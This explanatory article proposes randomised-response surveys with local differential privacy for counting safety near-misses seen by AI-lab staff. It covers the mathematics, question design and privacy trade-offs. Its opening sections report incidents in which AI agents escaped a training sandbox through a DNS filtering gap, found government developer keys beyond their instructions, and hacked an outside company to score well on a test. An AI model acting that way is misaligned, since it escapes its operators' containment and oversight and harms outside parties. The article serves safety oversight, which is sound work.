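# Counting Safety Near-Misses at AI Labs with Local Differential Privacy

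## Why staff hold back near-misses and how random noise can protect them

Local differential privacy is a way of collecting sensitive answers that randomly changes some of them before anyone receives them. The collector therefore cannot rely on any single answer. But the odds of a change are public, so with enough answers the collector can correct for the random changes and estimate what share of people had something to report. Google and Apple have used the method since the mid-2010s to gather statistics from browsers and phones. It developed from randomised response, a survey technique that dates from 1965.

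With the same method, an AI developer or a regulator could estimate how many of a lab's staff have seen a safety near-miss, while helping to protect those who have. Nobody appears to have published a survey of this kind on incidents at AI labs. The case for one therefore rests on mathematics, which is sound, and on what researchers have learned from asking sensitive questions in other settings, which may not apply to AI labs. The example used here is an invented lab with 1,000 staff, 40 of whom (4%) saw at least one near-miss in the past quarter. "The collector" means whoever receives the staff's answers, which could be the developer, a regulator or an outside body.

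### What counts as a near-miss, and why a rate matters

A near-miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. At an AI lab, it will often involve an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent got onto the public internet during a training run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the run should have had no live connection, because the agent's traffic went to a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which turns website names into network addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. In its safety case (the argument that the run was safe), OpenAI had assumed that the model could not get online and that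 monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

Other cases are milder. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents searching US government websites went beyond their instructions, as Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). At the Department of Education, they found developer keys that gave access to government data, though they gathered only public information. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, they took freely available material and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026, in which a swarm of hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked an outside company to do better on a cybersecurity test, caused real harm and so was not a near-miss.

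An individual report of the September event is useful because it describes the gap, which an engineer can then close. But such reports cannot show whether near-misses are becoming more common. Suppose a lab receives twelve reports in one quarter and twenty-four in the next. Near-misses may have doubled, or a new manager may have made people more willing to report them. The collector sees only the total and cannot tell how much each contributed. A survey that puts the same question to everyone, and that people can answer without fear, comes closer to separating a rise in near-misses from a rise in reporting.

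The labs already count some events automatically. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources as saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. That total is hard to interpret without a denominator, since the companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Anthropic has published at least one rate: its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox, a sealed testing environment, in 1.5% of certain test runs. Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial experiments in which the model could not solve the task without escaping.

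A rate of that kind describes a model under test conditions. Staff see other things, such as a safeguard that someone switched off for an afternoon or an agent that a colleague happened to stop in time. Automated logs may miss these events or record them as routine. A staff survey would record some of them, but it would count people, not events. The forty witnesses in the example might all have watched the same agent.

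Past disasters also give a reason to track events in which nothing went wrong. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply to AI labs an idea that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had documented erosion of the shuttle's O-ring seals for years, but each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable, and in the end those urging caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators dealt with small anomalies informally instead of reporting them systematically, so the information never reached anyone with the authority to act. If labs are drifting in the same way, a rising near-miss rate would be one of the few early signs. Barkett and colleagues argue by analogy and concede that the evidence from AI labs fits ordinary learning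 as well as drift. Among other measures, they recommend anonymous, no-fault reporting modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the American scheme for pilots and other aviation staff.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. It found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near-misses.

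### The evidence that staff hold back

Nobody has measured how many near-misses lab staff keep to themselves. That number is hard to measure, which is why a randomised survey is worth considering. For now, there is only indirect evidence about why people in organisations stay quiet, and some recent disputes at one lab.

The most systematic source is Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries, and coded what had pushed each person towards reporting and what had held them back. Three deterrents stood out:

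| Deterrent | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Social cost, such as losing standing among colleagues | 47–77% |
| Fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |

The ranges are wide because the record often didn't show whether a deterrent was present. The lower figure includes only cases with clear evidence of the deterrent, and the upper figure adds the cases Beri and Baker could not decide. The fear was reasonable, since between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most often harassment or unjust dismissal, and 43–57% suffered damage to their careers.

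All 30 people in the sample reported, so we can't tell from it how many others the deterrents stopped. The sample also leans towards famous cases, as Beri and Baker point out. The cases concern wrongdoing, most commonly fraud and safety violations, whereas a near-miss may involve no wrongdoer, so staff are probably more likely to stay silent about one. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seem to have acted partly from moral conviction, and a person who has watched an agent slip out of a sandbox and get caught may feel no comparable duty. Reporting still carries a social risk, since it may embarrass the colleague who configured the sandbox. Beri and Baker expect this risk to be high in AI because the industry is tight-knit.

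In the same study, half of the whistleblowers first went to someone inside their organisation, but by their last report at least 83% had gone outside. Beri and Baker interpret whistleblowing as a drawn-out process with many unsuccessful attempts. This fits the third deterrent in the table, since people try the internal route, see little come of it, and move on.

In the 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that some of them feared retaliation. They said ordinary whistleblower law protected them too little because it focuses on illegal acts, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies for a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.

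Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that they feared the company's communication about the firings had chilled a culture of open disagreement about safety. Korbak said the stated reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

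Koch and two co-authors take the researchers' side in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), an opinion piece that adds some details from the researchers' account. Wang, for instance, described accidentally opening an executive's email because of an IT error and reporting it within minutes. The writers help AI whistleblowers, and OpenAI has not published the evidence behind its decision, so an outsider cannot tell who is right. Who is right may not matter much for the design of a survey, because staff who watched the episode will have formed a view of what happens to people who discuss incidents with the wrong person, and they will answer the next questionnaire with that view in mind.

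Some evidence suggests that staff at AI labs do argue openly with each other about safety. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with arguments inside OpenAI and Anthropic about whether their unreleased models were safe. Several employees said executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. In reply, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. The sources did not want to be named in print, but they were describing ongoing internal debates. Staff can still be frank about policy in general while keeping quiet about a recent near-miss on their own team.

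Fear is only part of the reason near-misses go unreported. If Barkett and colleagues are right about drift, staff don't report some near-misses because they no longer find them odd. Random noise can't change that, and it does little for someone who believes no one will act on a report.

### The protections and channels that exist already

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against staff who raise safety concerns if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The law protects these staff when they report, on reasonable grounds, a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The largest developers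 must also run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief officers and directors at least every quarter.

From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive requires organisations with 50 or more workers to run an internal reporting channel, keep the reporter's identity confidential and give feedback within about three months. Each member state decides whether organisations must accept anonymous reports. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel in November 2025 that accepts anonymous reports and lets officials reply.

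Companies have added their own policies. In 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns and told US senators that it ran a 24-hour hotline for anonymous reports. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, Anthropic promised a process for staff to report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously.

Most of these arrangements apply to a danger of some defined size or the breach of a rule, and a near-miss may involve neither. The engineer who noticed the September gap in a lab's network filter would first have to decide whether it was a specific and substantial danger, and might have no protection under SB 53 if that guess was wrong. As described earlier, these channels also receive reports only from people willing to use them. Some laws separately require companies to report serious incidents. A survey would not replace the channels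 or those legal duties.

### Confidential, anonymous and locally private reports

People often use "confidential" and "anonymous" as if they meant the same thing. They describe different arrangements, and local privacy is a further one.

When a report is confidential, the collector knows who made it and promises not to reveal their identity. Even a sincere promise backed by law, as in the EU directive, can fail if a court orders disclosure, someone breaks into the system, or the people who made the promise leave and their successors decide not to keep it. The staff member therefore has to trust the collector and everyone who may later control the collector's files.

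An anonymous report carries no name, so the reporter doesn't have to trust anyone to keep it secret, but the contents may still identify them. If five people were on shift when an agent left its sandbox, an accurate description of the event narrows the possible reporters to those five. The writing style or the metadata (the time of submission, network address and device) may then reveal which of them wrote it. Of the four whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample who sought anonymity, two later lost it. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that leaving out a name protects people less than it seems to.

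With a locally private answer, the collector may know exactly who is answering but never holds a reliable answer. The staff member has a true answer, "yes" or "no", and a random process may change it before they send it. The collector receives only the result, the recorded answer. A thief who copied the file, or a manager who demanded it, would find a name beside a "yes" that may well have come from a coin flip.

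A randomised "yes" includes no account of what happened, so it cannot help anyone fix the gap in the filter. It works as a supplement to the other two kinds of report. The noise protects only the answer itself, so any other traces a respondent leaves while filling in the form need separate precautions.

### Two coins

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the idea in *Randomized Response: A Survey Technique for Eliminating Evasive Answer Bias* (1965). He was concerned that people asked about embarrassing matters lie or refuse to answer, which distorts survey estimates. He reasoned that people would have less reason to do either if the interviewer could not tell what an answer meant.

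The easiest version to follow uses two coins. The question is "Did you see at least one near-miss this quarter?" Each staff member tosses a coin where nobody else can see it. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they toss a second coin and answer "yes" for heads or "no" for tails.

Take someone who did see a near-miss. Half the time the first coin tells them to be truthful, and they say "yes". The other half of the time the second coin makes them say "yes" in one case out of two. Their chance of a recorded "yes" is ½ + ¼ = ¾. Someone who saw nothing says "yes" only when the first coin shows tails and the second shows heads, which has a chance of ¼. In the invented lab, if everyone follows the instructions, the expected result is this:

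| True answer | Staff | Recorded "yes" | Recorded "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| "No" | 960 | 240 | 720 |
| Total | 1,000 | 270 | 730 |

The collector sees only the bottom line. To get back to the true rate, note that the second coin adds 25 percentage points of "yes" answers whatever the truth may be, and that only half the staff answer truthfully. So

recorded share of "yes" = 0.25 + 0.5 × true rate

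and, turned round,

true rate = (recorded share − 0.25) / 0.5.

With 270 recorded "yes" answers out of 1,000, the estimate is (0.27 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.04, which matches the true rate of 4%. But 270 is the average count over many hypothetical surveys. In any real survey, the coin flips will produce somewhat more or fewer, and with 1,000 answers the estimate is typically off by almost three percentage points, which is a large error when the true rate is only 4%.

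The table also shows how much a leaked answer would reveal. Of the 270 people with a recorded "yes", 240 saw nothing. An outsider who knew only the overall rate would give any staff member a 1 in 25 chance of having seen a near-miss. Seeing that person's recorded "yes" should raise the estimate to 30 in 270, or 1 in 9, which is a real increase but far from proof.

Warner's own device was a spinner that pointed either to the sensitive group or to its opposite. The respondent said only whether it had pointed to their own group. If the spinner lands on the sensitive group three times in four, each recorded answer has the same probability as with the two coins.

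### The definition of local differential privacy

The amount of cover that the coins give can be written as a single number. Let x and x′ be any two true answers a person might have, and y any answer the collector might record. A randomising procedure satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for every choice of x, x′ and y,

Pr[recorded answer is y, given true answer x] ≤ e^ε × Pr[recorded answer is y, given true answer x′].

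Under local differential privacy, no recorded answer is more than e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under another. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy level, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. At ε = 0, the recorded answer has no connection with the truth, so it is perfectly private but useless. Direct questioning has no finite ε. An honest person who saw no near-miss never says "yes", so a "yes" reveals that the person saw one.

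With the two coins, a recorded "yes" has probability ¾ if the truth is "yes" and ¼ if the truth is "no", a ratio of 3. For a recorded "no" the probabilities are swapped, so the ratio is again 3. Hence e^ε = 3, and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A recorded answer can multiply an observer's odds that a given person saw a near-miss by at most 3. In the example, the odds rose from 1:24 to 1:8.

The computer scientists Alexandre Evfimievski, Johannes Gehrke and Ramakrishnan Srikant stated a guarantee of this kind, which Warner had not, in *Limiting Privacy Breaches in Privacy Preserving Data Mining* (2003). Their setting had no interviewers. Many clients each send a randomised record to a server that looks for patterns. They saw that noise which hides people well on average can still fail to protect an individual when a rare combination of values happens to survive it. They therefore capped the ratio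 between the probabilities of the same output under any two inputs. The cap, γ (gamma), plays the part of e^ε and limits how far anyone's belief can move. This limit holds whatever that person believed beforehand, which matters at a lab, where a manager may already suspect someone.

In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith used a similar ratio to define what became differential privacy. They assumed that a trusted party holds everyone's true data and adds noise only to what it publishes. In *What Can We Learn Privately?* (2008), Shiva Kasiviswanathan, Homin Lee, Nissim, Sofya Raskhodnikova and Smith examined the case without a trusted party. They called procedures in which each person randomises their own data "local", and treated randomised response as the basic example. They also proved that local procedures can learn essentially anything that can be learned from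 estimated averages over a population, though they may need many more people. The share of staff who have seen a near-miss is one of the simplest such averages, so a local procedure can estimate it.

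## Writing the question and choosing how answers are randomised

This kind of survey counts people, but a lab or regulator will often want to count events. The survey's designers have to resolve this mismatch before they choose a randomising method, because no method can fix a question that measures the wrong thing.

### People and events

Asking "Did you see at least one near-miss this quarter?" estimates the share of staff who saw one or more. Suppose one agent leaves its sandbox this quarter and six people see it. Next quarter six agents leave their sandboxes, each seen by a different person. In the lab of 1,000, the true rate is 0.6% in both quarters, although the number of events has risen sixfold. If one engineer had seen all six, the rate would have fallen to 0.1%. The rate can also rise when nothing has become more dangerous, for instance because the lab puts more people on shift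 to watch each run.

The same gap appears in research on workplace harassment. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi clothing maker. The 2022 draft estimated that supervisors had harassed about 17% of workers, and that over 80% of production teams, which averaged nine people, had at least one such worker. The two figures point to different remedies, since a company can dismiss a few supervisors but hardly four-fifths of them. A lab could likewise estimate what share of its teams have encountered a near-miss, but it would have to attach a team label to every answer, which narrows down who gave it.

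The choice of verb also affects how many people answer "yes". Boudreau and colleagues cite an earlier survey of garment workers in which 20% said they had witnessed physical harassment and 1% said they had experienced it. Several people can witness one incident, and witnesses may also have less to fear from reporting it, but the figures don't show how much each explanation contributes. At a lab, "Did you see" will get more "yes" answers than "Did it happen on a system you run". The extra answers help because the noise stays about the same size however many people have something to report, but one event can be counted many times.

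It is probably better to use the yes/no rate to measure how widely staff encounter near-misses, with the wording fixed so that quarters are comparable, and to count events from logs and ordinary reports. Asking "Were you the first to notice a near-miss?" would come closer to counting events, because only one person per event can truthfully answer "yes". But colleagues may disagree about who noticed first, and when they agree, they know whose answer to look for.

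### The definition and the recall period

Staff need a definition with cases on both sides of the line. OpenAI's September event would count, and the Hugging Face attack, which did real harm, would not. Other cases need a ruling in advance. A red-team test, in which a model is supposed to try to escape, shouldn't count if it went as planned. Nor should an event that someone only heard about, or a single all-hands email about one incident would let the whole company answer "yes". A usable wording might be:

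> Between 1 October and 31 December, did you personally see, live or in logs, an event at work that could have caused serious harm but did not? Leave out tests that went as planned and events you only heard about. If you are unsure, answer "no".

The correction for noise removes the random changes to answers but not honest misunderstandings caused by a loose definition. If 3% of the 960 staff who saw nothing serious count some routine glitch as a near-miss, about 29 extra people have a true answer of "yes", and the survey will be estimating 6.9% instead of 4%. A "prefer not to say" button outside the randomising step is also a problem, because the collector would see exactly who pressed it.

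A longer recall period produces more "yes" answers. If 4% of staff saw a near-miss each quarter, independently of who saw one before, about 15% would see at least one in a year. The noise would hardly change, so an annual question is much more likely to detect a signal. But people forget minor events and tend to misdate striking older ones as falling within the period, and some staff will have joined partway through. An annual figure also arrives late at a company that replaces its models every few months. Quarterly surveys give four readings a year, but each one reveals a little more about the same people, and these privacy losses add up. Fixed calendar dates are better than "the past three months", which covers a different period for someone who answers two weeks late.

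### A yes/no question

The two coins described earlier are one setting of symmetric randomised response. The randomiser keeps the true answer with probability p and reverses it with probability q, where

p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and q = 1 / (1 + e^ε).

The ratio of p to q is exactly e^ε, the largest that privacy level ε allows. With the coins, e^ε = 3 and p = ¾. At ε = 1, p is about 0.73.

The correction used for the coins works for any p above ½. Write π for the true rate and R for the recorded share of "yes" among n answers. On average,

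R = πp + (1 − π)q = q + π(p − q),

and solving for π gives the estimate

π̂ = (R − q) / (p − q).

Over many hypothetical surveys the estimates average out to π exactly, which is what statisticians mean by "unbiased".

For the variance, treat each recorded answer as the toss of a weighted coin. Its variance is p(1 − p) for a person who saw a near-miss and q(1 − q) for one who did not. Because q = 1 − p, both equal pq. The share R averages n independent answers, so its variance is pq/n, and dividing by p − q multiplies that by 1/(p − q)²:

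Var(π̂) = pq / (n(p − q)²) = e^ε / (n(e^ε − 1)²).

The standard error is the square root of this variance. With two coins and 1,000 staff, it is almost three percentage points, as mentioned earlier. The formula doesn't include the true rate, so the noise is as large when 4% of staff have seen something as when 40% have. This is the main difficulty with using the method for rare events.

The formula applies when everyone in the group of interest answers. For a random sample from a larger group, *Strict Optimality of Frequency and Distribution Estimation Under Local Differential Privacy* (Pan, 2026) adds the ordinary sampling variance π(1 − π)/n. In the example, that would raise the variance by about 5%.

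Among yes/no schemes with a given ε, the symmetric one has the widest gap between p and q and the smallest variance. Han and Hashimoto (2026) restate this result in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, which uses randomised response for a different purpose. They also give the privacy level for unequal switching rates. If a true "yes" comes out as "yes" with probability a, and a true "no" comes out as "yes" with probability b, then ε is the larger of ln(a/b) and ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

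If a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, the ratios are 2 for a recorded "yes" and 3 for a recorded "no", so ε = ln 3, the same as for the coins. But the added noise in the "yes" answers narrows the gap between the two probabilities from 0.5 to 0.4 and roughly doubles the variance at a true rate of 4%.

Pan proves a lower bound on the error that covers any number of possible answers and any kind of recorded output. With two possible answers, the bound equals the variance above, so a more elaborate output, such as one with a third option meaning "pass", would not reduce the error. The bound applies to unbiased estimates. A collector who replaces negative estimates with zero will usually get closer to the truth but introduce a slight upward bias. This loses no privacy because it is post-processing. The optimality also assumes that people follow the instructions and that "no" deserves as much protection as "yes",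 though designs that protect only "yes" drop the second assumption.

### A few categories

A lab may want to know what kind of near-miss people saw. The form could offer five answers: none; an agent left its permitted environment; someone bypassed or switched off a safeguard; a model obtained data or credentials it should not have had; something else. "None" counts as an answer, so k = 5. Anyone who saw two kinds can pick only one, and the form should ask for the more serious.

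Separate yes/no questions for the four kinds of near-miss give much noisier estimates than the single five-answer list, though they look simpler. Privacy losses add up across questions, so an overall ε of 1 leaves 0.25 for each. Seeam, Zheng and Hu (2025), in *Frequency Estimation of Correlated Multi-attribute Data under Local Differential Privacy*, describe this splitting as a main source of noise in surveys with many questions. By the variance formulas, each of the four rates would have about eight times the variance it has with the single list. Asking each person one of the four questions at random avoids the split, but then only a quarter of the staff answer each question, and the variance is still nearly double that of the single list.

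Four methods handle lists, and they differ in what the respondent's device sends.

In k-ary randomised response, each person's report contains one answer from the list. It is the true answer with probability p = e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1), and each wrong answer has probability q = 1/(e^ε + k − 1). To estimate the true share of an answer, the collector subtracts q from its recorded share and divides by p − q, just as with yes/no questions. At ε = 1 and k = 5, p is about 0.40 and q about 0.15. If 20 of the 1,000 staff saw an agent leave its environment, the collector should expect about 154 records of that answer, with only about 8 coming from those 20 people.

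*Optimizing Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2017) introduced optimised unary encoding. The device writes a row of k bits, with a 1 in the position of the true answer and 0s elsewhere. It randomises each bit separately. The 1 stays a 1 with probability ½, and each 0 becomes a 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), about 0.27 at ε = 1. The device sends the whole row, which may contain several 1s or none. For each answer, the collector calculates the share of rows with a 1 in that position and corrects it in the usual way, with p = ½ and q = 1/(e^ε + 1).

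*Improving the utility of locally differentially private protocols* (2021) gives the privacy level of any such scheme as ln[p(1 − q)/((1 − p)q)]. The rows for two different true answers differ in two positions, so the ratios at those positions multiply. With the values above, the expression equals ε. "Optimised" refers to the unequal treatment of 1s and 0s. Nearly everyone has a 0 in the position of a rare answer, so most of the noise comes from 0s that turn into 1s. The scheme makes these flips rarer than a symmetric scheme would.

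Local hashing shortens the list of answers before randomising. Each device randomly picks a hash function, a public rule that sorts the k answers into g buckets. It finds the bucket that holds the true answer, applies g-ary randomised response to the bucket, and sends the result together with the hash function. For each possible answer, the collector counts the reports whose hash function puts that answer in the reported bucket. An answer other than the respondent's own lands in the reported bucket with probability 1/g, so the collector subtracts the matches expected by chance. Using fewer buckets puts more answers in each, which makes a report less informative, but using more buckets requires more noise to hide the right one. *Frequency Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (2021) shows that g = e^ε + 1 balances these effects, which rounds to four buckets at ε = 1.

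In subset selection, the device sends a set of ω different answers. *On the Risks of Collecting Multidimensional Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that the best ω is about k/(e^ε + 1). With probability ωe^ε/(ωe^ε + k − ω), the device includes the true answer and picks the other ω − 1 at random from the wrong answers. Otherwise it picks all ω from the wrong answers. When ω = 1, the method is identical to k-ary randomised response.

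Arcolezi (2026), in *Private Frequency Estimation Via Residue Number Systems*, puts the approximate variances side by side. For k-ary randomised response the variance is

(e^ε + k − 2) / (n(e^ε − 1)²),

which grows with the length of the list. For subset selection it is

4e^ε / (n(e^ε − 1)²),

whatever the length, and optimised unary encoding and local hashing share this value. It is exactly four times the variance of a yes/no question at the same ε, so the standard error is twice as large. The k-ary method has the smaller variance when e^ε + k − 2 < 4e^ε, that is, when

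k < 3e^ε + 2.

This allows up to 6 answers at ε = 0.5, 10 at ε = 1, and 24 at ε = 2. Both formulas leave out a term proportional to the answer's true share, which is negligible for the rare answers a lab cares about here.

For subset selection, though, 4e^ε/(n(e^ε − 1)²) describes long lists, and it overstates the error on short ones. Working from the exact expression in Pan gives these standard errors for a rare answer at ε = 1, as multiples of the error of a yes/no question:

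| Answers on the list | k-ary randomised response | Subset selection | Unary encoding or local hashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.79 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.99 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 2.76 | 1.87 | 2.00 |

Until recently it was unclear whether some undiscovered method might do much better. One earlier lower bound was as low as 1/512 of subset selection's error. Pan closed the gap for surveys of any size by proving an exact bound on the total squared error and showing that subset selection reaches it whenever the ideal handful size is a whole number. *Fundamental Limit of Discrete Distribution Estimation under Utility-Optimized Local Differential Privacy* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact rule for that size, taken from earlier work. A handful of one is best as long as e^ε is at least √((k − 1)(k − 2)/2). By that rule, the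 plain k-ary method is optimal for up to 5 answers at ε = 1 and up to 11 at ε = 2.

At ε = 1, unary encoding and hashing match the simplest method at the limit of 10 answers, while subset selection has a smaller error from six answers. Subset selection's gain is modest, with a standard error about 7% smaller at eight answers and 12% smaller at ten. A lab that keeps to five answers can use the simplest method, since no other unbiased method has a smaller total error.

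Most of the newer work deals with lists of thousands of web pages or words, where message size and the collector's computing time become serious problems. Pan tests methods on clicks from a Hungarian news site with 26,000 possible values. Arcolezi proposes a variant of subset selection that sends shorter messages with about the same accuracy. A staff survey doesn't have these problems, because one answer out of five fits into three bits.

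Arcolezi also compares how often an attacker who sees one record would guess the true answer, and the attacker is right most often against k-ary randomised response. With five equally likely answers and ε = 1, the attacker would be right 40% of the time. But the answers at a lab are far from equally likely. When 96% of staff saw nothing, the attacker's best strategy is to ignore the record and guess "none".

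Using a list of answers also makes the estimate of the overall rate less precise, which the approximate formulas don't show. The overall rate is one minus the share who answered "none", and the term those formulas omit is large for an answer that common. With five answers, ε = 1 and a true rate of 4%, the variance of the estimate is almost four times what a plain yes/no question would give, so the standard error is roughly double.

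### A capped count

Asking "How many near-misses did you see?" seems the natural way to count events. The answer needs a cap, because the noise has to hide the difference between the lowest and highest possible answers. With a cap of three, the options would be 0, 1, 2, and 3 or more.

If only the average matters, one recorded bit per person is enough. A person with a true count of c, under a cap of m, first chooses a provisional "yes" with probability c/m and "no" otherwise. They then apply symmetric randomised response to that provisional answer. The chance of a recorded "yes" rises in equal steps from q for a count of zero to p for a count of m. If R is the share of recorded answers that are "yes", the collector estimates the average count as m(R − q)/(p − q).

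This is a rescaled form of a one-bit method by John Duchi and colleagues. *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares that method with two others. For numbers between −1 and 1 at ε = 1, the one-bit method has a maximum variance per person of about 4.7. The maximum is about 5.2 for the piecewise mechanism, which records a value from a continuous range and favours values near the truth, and 8 for adding noise from a Laplace distribution. For people at the bottom of the scale, where most staff will be, the one-bit method's variance falls to 3.7.

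Even so, asking for a count is a worse choice than asking a yes/no question. The factor m in the estimator also multiplies the error, so with a cap of three the standard error is about three times that of the yes/no rate. If the 40 witnesses saw 50 near-misses between them, the signal grows only from 0.04 to 0.05 per person. Treating 0, 1, 2 and 3 as categories and averaging afterwards shows how the counts are spread, but the error is even larger, about four times that of the yes/no rate at ε = 1.

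The cap also biases the result downwards. If an engineer on the monitoring team saw thirty near-misses, the average counts only three of them. Zhao and colleagues discuss a related case in which people hold very different numbers of items and the designer has to discard those above a limit. They know of no analysis of where to set the limit or how much bias it causes.

In principle, the one-bit method could also correct for several people witnessing the same event. Each person would count an event as one divided by its number of witnesses, then add up their fractions, capping the total at one. Six people who watched the same agent would count a sixth each, for a total of one event, while six who each saw a different agent would total six. The standard error would be the same as for a yes/no question. But if all forty witnesses in the invented lab had watched the same agent, the quantity to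 estimate would shrink from 4% to 0.1%, far less than the noise of almost three percentage points. Witnesses also rarely know how many colleagues read the same log.

### Designs that protect only the "yes"

The symmetric method protects a "no" as strongly as a "yes". A one-sided design leaves every "yes" alone and randomises only the "no" answers. In hard garbling, the survey system does this by turning a fixed share of "no" answers into "yes". Safely Report's *Garbling*, the documentation of a survey tool built around the idea, gives the rule as

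recorded answer = r + (1 − r)η,

where r is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and η is 1 with the chosen switching probability and 0 otherwise. The tool supports only yes/no questions. It can also switch an exact share of a group's answers, which lowers the error but depends on trusting whoever runs the system.

The statistician Naurang Singh Mangat proposed a version in which respondents switch their answers themselves. Tirmazi (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters*, describes it as each person answering truthfully with some probability and otherwise saying "yes" whatever the truth. If everyone complies, the recorded answers have the same probabilities as under hard garbling. But Mangat's version requires some people who saw nothing to say that they did, and some will refuse. Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, argue from theory that leaving the randomising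 to respondents is no better than direct questioning when people fear retaliation.

With a switching rate s, the estimate is (R − s)/(1 − s) and its variance is (1 − π)s/(n(1 − s)). Heath, in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, gives the rate in the Bangladeshi field trial as 20%. At that rate, the invented lab would on average produce these records:

| True answer | Staff | Recorded "yes" | Recorded "no" |
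|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| "No" | 960 | 192 | 768 |
| Total | 1,000 | 232 | 768 |

A recorded "yes" is five times as likely from someone who reported a near-miss as from someone who did not, since the probabilities are 1 and 0.2. It raises an observer's odds that a given person reported one from 1:24 to 5:24, a probability of about 17%. A recorded "no" reveals the person's answer, because its probability is 0.8 for someone who answered "no" and zero for someone who reported a near-miss. No finite ε can satisfy the definition when one probability is 0.8 and the other is zero, so hard garbling is not locally differentially private. Tirmazi uses a weaker, asymmetric guarantee to describe Mangat's version. At this switching rate, that guarantee gives a limit of ln 5, about 1.6, for a recorded "yes" and no useful limit for a "no".

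The case for accepting this is that "no" is usually harmless. Yoon and colleagues use the question "Have you violated a policy?", where only "yes" could hurt the person answering. Utility-optimised local differential privacy formalises this idea. The designer decides which true answers are sensitive and divides the possible recorded answers into protected and invertible outputs. A protected output must satisfy the usual e^ε limit for every pair of true answers. An invertible output can come from only one true answer, which must be non-sensitive, so it reveals that answer to the collector. Hard garbling at 20% fits this definition with ε = ln 5, where "yes" is the protected output and "no" is the invertible one.

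The definition also covers lists of answers. Suppose that only "none" is harmless among the five answers and that ε = ln 5. The randomiser records a sensitive answer correctly with probability 62.5% and as each of the other three sensitive answers with probability 12.5%, but never as "none". It records a true "none" correctly with probability 50% and as each sensitive answer with probability 12.5%. Yoon and colleagues prove that, when only one answer is sensitive, no scheme meeting the definition has a smaller worst-case error in large surveys than this simple one. By their formula, the same is true for the five-answer list when ε is above about 1.24.

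With s = e^(−ε), the design with the weaker guarantee protects a recorded "yes" as well as a symmetric design does, and its variance is (1 − π)(1 − e^(−ε)) times as large. At a true rate of 4%, its standard error is 22% smaller when ε = 1 and 12% smaller when ε = ln 5.

For near-misses, that is a small gain for the protection staff give up, because a "no" at a lab can cause harm. Suppose five people were on shift, and their manager knows that exactly one of them saw the agent escape and said so in the survey. With a 20% switching rate, there is a 41% chance that the other four are all recorded as "no", and then the only "yes" identifies the witness with certainty. With the two coins, one "yes" and four "no" answers would raise the manager's suspicion of that person from 20% to 69%, which is uncomfortable but not proof. A recorded "no" can also be used against the person who gave it. If it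 later comes out that an engineer was at the console during an escape, an unprotected "no" proves that the engineer kept quiet about it.

### Which design suits which question

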